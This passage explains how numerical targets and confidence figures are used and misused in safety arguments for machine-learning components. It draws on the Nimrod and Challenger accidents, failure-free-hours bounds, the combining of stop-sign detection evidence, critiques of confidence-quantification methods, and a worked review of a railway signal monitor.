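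The Choquet integral can therefore express that nothing replaces the monitor, but only if the team already knows this. The team also has to choose a weight for each combination of attributes. Four attributes have 14 combinations besides "none" and "all", and two dozen have nearly 17 million, so in practice someone has to simplify.

A cruder rule takes the lowest score as the overall score. The component then gets 0.20 and fails, however good its records are. But this rule treats every property as indispensable. The Collins Aerospace network that recommends a cruising altitude might score badly on explainability, yet the FAA and the company agreed on evidence that did not centre on explanations. The rule also treats 0.20 as equally bad on every scale, although different experts may have drawn up the scales.

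An assessor can avoid both problems by dropping the overall score. The safety argument already sets out which properties it relies on and why, so each property can have its own requirement in its own units, such as a share of failures detected or a warning time in seconds. An overall score is still useful outside the argument. For example, a company with fifty models and a small safety team could use one to decide which model to examine first.

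### How a target misleads

Separate targets can also mislead. Piorkowski, Hind and Richards write in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022) that a metric is at best a proxy for the characteristic of interest, and that people who work with AI metrics tend to confuse the two. Even for a single property such as explanation faithfulness, common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

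Robustness, a popular proxy for reliability, doesn't require correct answers. A model that answers "clear" to every image is perfectly robust. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) therefore counts a stable answer only if it is also correct, and estimates how likely a model is to misclassify its next input, including inputs with small disturbances.

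Their results depended heavily on the choice of measure. They trained one network on ordinary images and another on images altered to fool it.

| Training | Errors on ordinary test images | Estimated errors with small disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| On altered images | 16.3% | 9.7% |

With a target of 10 per cent, either network could pass or fail, depending on the measure. The right measure depends on the conditions in which the component will be used. Dong and colleagues assume that all disturbances within a small range are equally likely, which is a poor description of dirt on a lens. They also assume that their data represent real use, but accept that this may not hold in practice because developers often collect equal numbers of each category.

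A target also changes what developers do. Suppose the railway team accepts the explainability claim if the highlighted region covers the correct signal in at least 95 of 100 images. An engineer then crops the images more tightly to save computing time. The figure rises to 100 because a highlighted region of the usual size can hardly miss a signal that fills the picture, so the team has learned nothing new about what the model relies on.

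A team can meet a numerical target by chance, without cheating or improving the model. Suppose a model's true score is 0.68, the target is 0.70, and random variation in the test has a standard deviation of 0.02. The model has a 16 per cent chance of passing. If the team trains ten versions that are no better and tests each one separately, the chance that at least one passes is 82 per cent. An assessor who sees only the successful test will think the team improved the model.

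Averages can also hide rare hazards. If 50 of 10,000 test images show people in wheelchairs, a detector can miss all 50 and still be right on 99.5 per cent of the images. Developers can avoid this by setting separate targets for the groups that the hazard analysis identifies, and by collecting enough extra images of the small groups to measure performance on them reliably.

Finally, whatever has no number tends to be left out of the argument. Dong and colleagues' template for an object detector starts with the claim that the detector is safe enough and divides it by safety-related property. They develop the branch for reliability but not the one for security and interpretability. Within reliability, they list four functions: classifying an object when it first appears, locating it, doing so in time, and tracking it afterwards. They develop only the classification claim, so the final probability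 covers only the reliability of classification.

Dong and colleagues mark the missing parts, and a research paper on reliability doesn't need to solve interpretability. The danger is that a company will copy the template, fill in the probability and leave the other branches unfinished. An assessor should treat those branches like an open defeater, and the top claim as unsupported until the company finishes or removes them.

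### Why use numbers at all

Arguments without numbers can fail just as badly. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel ignited by an exposed hot pipe. Haddon-Cave led the official review of the accident, the Nimrod Review of 2009.

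The aircraft's safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the review's finding quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. It was "riddled with errors" and missed the key dangers. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces a passage in which the review blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people involved treated the safety case as paperwork. The review concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

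A claim such as "the fire risk is acceptable" leaves plenty of room for wishful thinking because no observation clearly contradicts it. If the target is fewer than one fire in a given number of flying hours, a count of fires can show that it was missed. Bloomfield and Rushby give another example of vague wording from the planning of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, when people understood "fair chance" differently.

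Piorkowski and colleagues add that numbers allow objective, consistent comparisons between systems. They cite US limits on how many kilowatt-hours a refrigerator may use in a year. That target works unusually well because the test directly measures energy use, which is what the law is meant to limit. The properties of an ML component can rarely be measured so directly.

A team that treats a safety case as paperwork, the attitude that the Nimrod Review described, can fill in a table of scores just as carelessly. Bloomfield and Rushby also mention the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers worried about seals in cold weather while managers relied on calculated risk figures that were far too low.

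### What a clean record can show

A long record of successful flights, like the Nimrod's, supports a narrower claim than "safe anyway". If *p* is the probability of failure in each of *n* independent trials, the formula for sampling labels gives a clean record a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

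For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. A component with no failures in *n* independent trials therefore has a failure rate below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. The same formula holds when *n* is hours of operation, if the failure rate is constant.

The table gives the hours needed for three targets, and how long 1,000 vehicles running 3,000 hours a year would take to complete them.

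| Target failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 4 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 10 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

A single failure raises the last requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. If the assessor wants 99.99 per cent confidence instead of 95, the system has to run for 9.2 billion hours without a failure. Retraining restarts the count, unless the team can argue that the old hours still apply to the new model.

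Consecutive video frames show almost the same scene, so 100,000 frames from 500 journeys are closer to 500 independent trials than to 100,000. Simulation can supply more hours cheaply, but then the result depends on how well the simulator matches the world.

No test programme can show directly that an ML component fails less than once in a billion hours. A team with such a target has to add independent safeguards, so that tests need to show only that each part meets a much less demanding target.

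### Combining evidence under one target

A team may then have several kinds of evidence for the same target. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) show how to combine them in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*. They observe that most safety arguments include only the test result in the calculation and describe everything else in words. Leaving out the system's monitor can make a good system look inadequate, while leaving out errors in the data can make a poor one look safe.

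Their example is a component that looks for stop signs. The target is that it misses a sign without giving a warning in no more than 0.2 per cent of cases, with 99.99 per cent confidence. If tests were the only consideration, the component would have to miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 images. An actual count of 200 would be exactly 0.2 per cent, and the lower limit allows for luck. Kläs and colleagues then add other considerations one at a time:

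- **Use outside the operating domain.** The component is meant for German roads, but cars cross borders and signs change. Experts estimate that 0.05 per cent of uses fall outside the domain. Nobody has tested the component there, so Kläs and colleagues assume that it always fails.
- **Detection of misses.** A monitor flags 85 of about 200 missed signs. Allowing for chance, the team can count on it to catch 30 per cent.
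- **Detection of the wrong country.** Half the uses outside the domain are abroad, and satellite positioning catches 99 per cent of those.
- **Wrong labels.** If 0.1 per cent of the test labels are wrong, the worst case is that each one hides a miss.

| Considerations included | Highest miss rate that tests may show | The same, allowing for wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 0.20% | 0.10% |
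| Adding use outside the domain | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Adding detection of misses | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Adding detection of the wrong country | 0.25% | 0.15% |

These rates are upper limits at the required confidence, so the observed rates have to be lower. With tests alone, allowing for wrong labels lowers the limit from fewer than 149 misses to fewer than 64. In this example, checking the labels would strengthen the argument more than the monitor does.

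The calculation also depends heavily on the experts' opinion. Their figure of 0.05 per cent accounts for a quarter of the permitted failures. If the true figure were 0.2 per cent, it would account for all of them before any detection, and no test result could be good enough. An assessor should therefore ask how the experts arrived at their figure.

Kläs and colleagues also deliberately leave some things out of the calculation. They recommend advanced detectors of unfamiliar inputs as a last line of defence, but consider it questionable to count them in the result, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the operating domain from which to estimate their effect. They work out the arithmetic for wrong labels but leave biased and incomplete datasets to later work.

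Their argument requires the team to show that it has met the target and, in a separate branch, that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. They require the second because some targets are easy to meet. An unreliable warning light may still be better than none, so its permitted failure rate can be high. A team that only had to meet that target could stop while further improvements were still practicable.

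### Numbers for confidence

The stop-sign target concerns how often a component fails. Other numbers measure how confident someone is that a safety argument is right. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve ways to calculate this confidence. Nine gave implausible results on variations of their own examples. Two others had no worked example to reproduce, and the last one's example was unsuitable for the exercise.

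One method combined the evidence about 21 hazards into one score for the whole system. When Graydon and Holloway replaced good evidence about one hazard with evidence that strongly suggested the team had not eliminated it, the score fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, and the argument still passed. They then merged 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence about it, and the score dropped to 0.08. A team could therefore pass or fail depending on how finely it divided its list of hazards.

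With another method, reducing confidence that the list was complete from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent lowered confidence in safety only from 90.0 to 86.4 per cent.

Another method rated the trustworthiness of a hazard log with four questions, including whether there was information on its writers' competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined a log written by two engineers with a long, well-documented history of incompetence. The correct answer to every question was still yes, so the log could get the highest rating.

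Few of the proposals came with evidence beyond an example with a plausible result. One included an experiment with 31 master's students, and another included a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway suggest more demanding tests, such as whether different people reach similar scores for the same argument and whether low scores are associated with accidents.

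Bloomfield and Rushby answer that most of the strange results come from calculating confidence in arguments that a logical check would already have rejected. This deals well with the undermined hazard, since a reviewer would have to resolve it before calculating anything. Their answer on dividing claims is less complete. If an argument rests on two claims with 95 and 50 per cent confidence, the average is 72.5 per cent. Splitting the stronger claim into ten parts, each with 95 per cent confidence, raises the average to 90.9 per cent. They call this contrived, because evidence from a tenth of a test campaign should give less confidence than evidence from the whole campaign. That is true, but the formula doesn't include this adjustment, so the person who assigns the figures has to remember to lower them for the separate parts.

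They also describe a calculation that every team with an extreme target should try. Let *P* be the probability that the safety argument is right, R₁ the risk if it is right and R₂ the risk if it is wrong. The overall risk is

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂.

Suppose an argument concludes that a system fails once in a billion hours. The assessor is 99 per cent sure that the argument is right, and if it is wrong, the system would fail once in 10,000 hours. The overall risk is then about one failure in a million hours, a thousand times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 per cent of doubt. Making the system more reliable would barely reduce that risk. The 99 per cent is a subjective judgement, but the conclusion would be much the same with 98 or 99.5.

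### How to review a number

A misreading is dangerous when the network reads a red signal as "proceed". Suppose the railway team claims that its component is monitorable because the monitor meets a target of rejecting 99 per cent of these misreadings. A reviewer can examine the claim in six steps.

1. **Name the proxy.** The reviewer writes down exactly what the team counted. Testers added artificial fog, dirt and glare to images of red signals until they had 600 that the network misread. The monitor rejected 597 of them, or 99.5 per cent.

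2. **Argue its link to the claim.** The claim is about misreadings on the line, so the team has to show that fog, dirt and glare cause most of them. The low-sun error counts against this, because the monitor accepted those images and none like them was among the 600.

3. **Justify the threshold.** The safety assessment allows one unnoticed misreading per 100,000 red signals, and the network misreads one in 1,000, so the monitor may miss one misreading in 100. That is a good reason for 99 per cent, but the test does not yet establish it. With three misses in 600, the true miss rate could be as high as 1.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Where no such derivation exists, Dong and colleagues list principles that regulators already use. French railway law, for example, requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones.

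4. **Say what it leaves out.** The figure does not cover false alarms, signals missing from the map, readings of a neighbouring track's signal, or staff who switch the monitor off. Each needs its own claim or a reason why the argument can do without one.

5. **Add evidence of another kind.** Another thousand foggy images would share the weaknesses of the first 600. The team could instead prove that the brake control treats every rejected reading as red, and send an observer on trial runs to record each signal independently of the camera. Burton and Herd likewise want statistical results to have qualitative support.

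6. **State what would withdraw the claim.** The team should decide this before the train enters service. A new camera or a retrained model would be enough, and so would a single unnoticed misreading. At the permitted rate, a train that meets 20 red signals a day would have one about every 14 years. One in the first year would have a probability of about 7 per cent, so it would not prove that the rate was too high. The team should still suspend the claim until it knows the cause, because the same cause could mislead every other train that carries the model.
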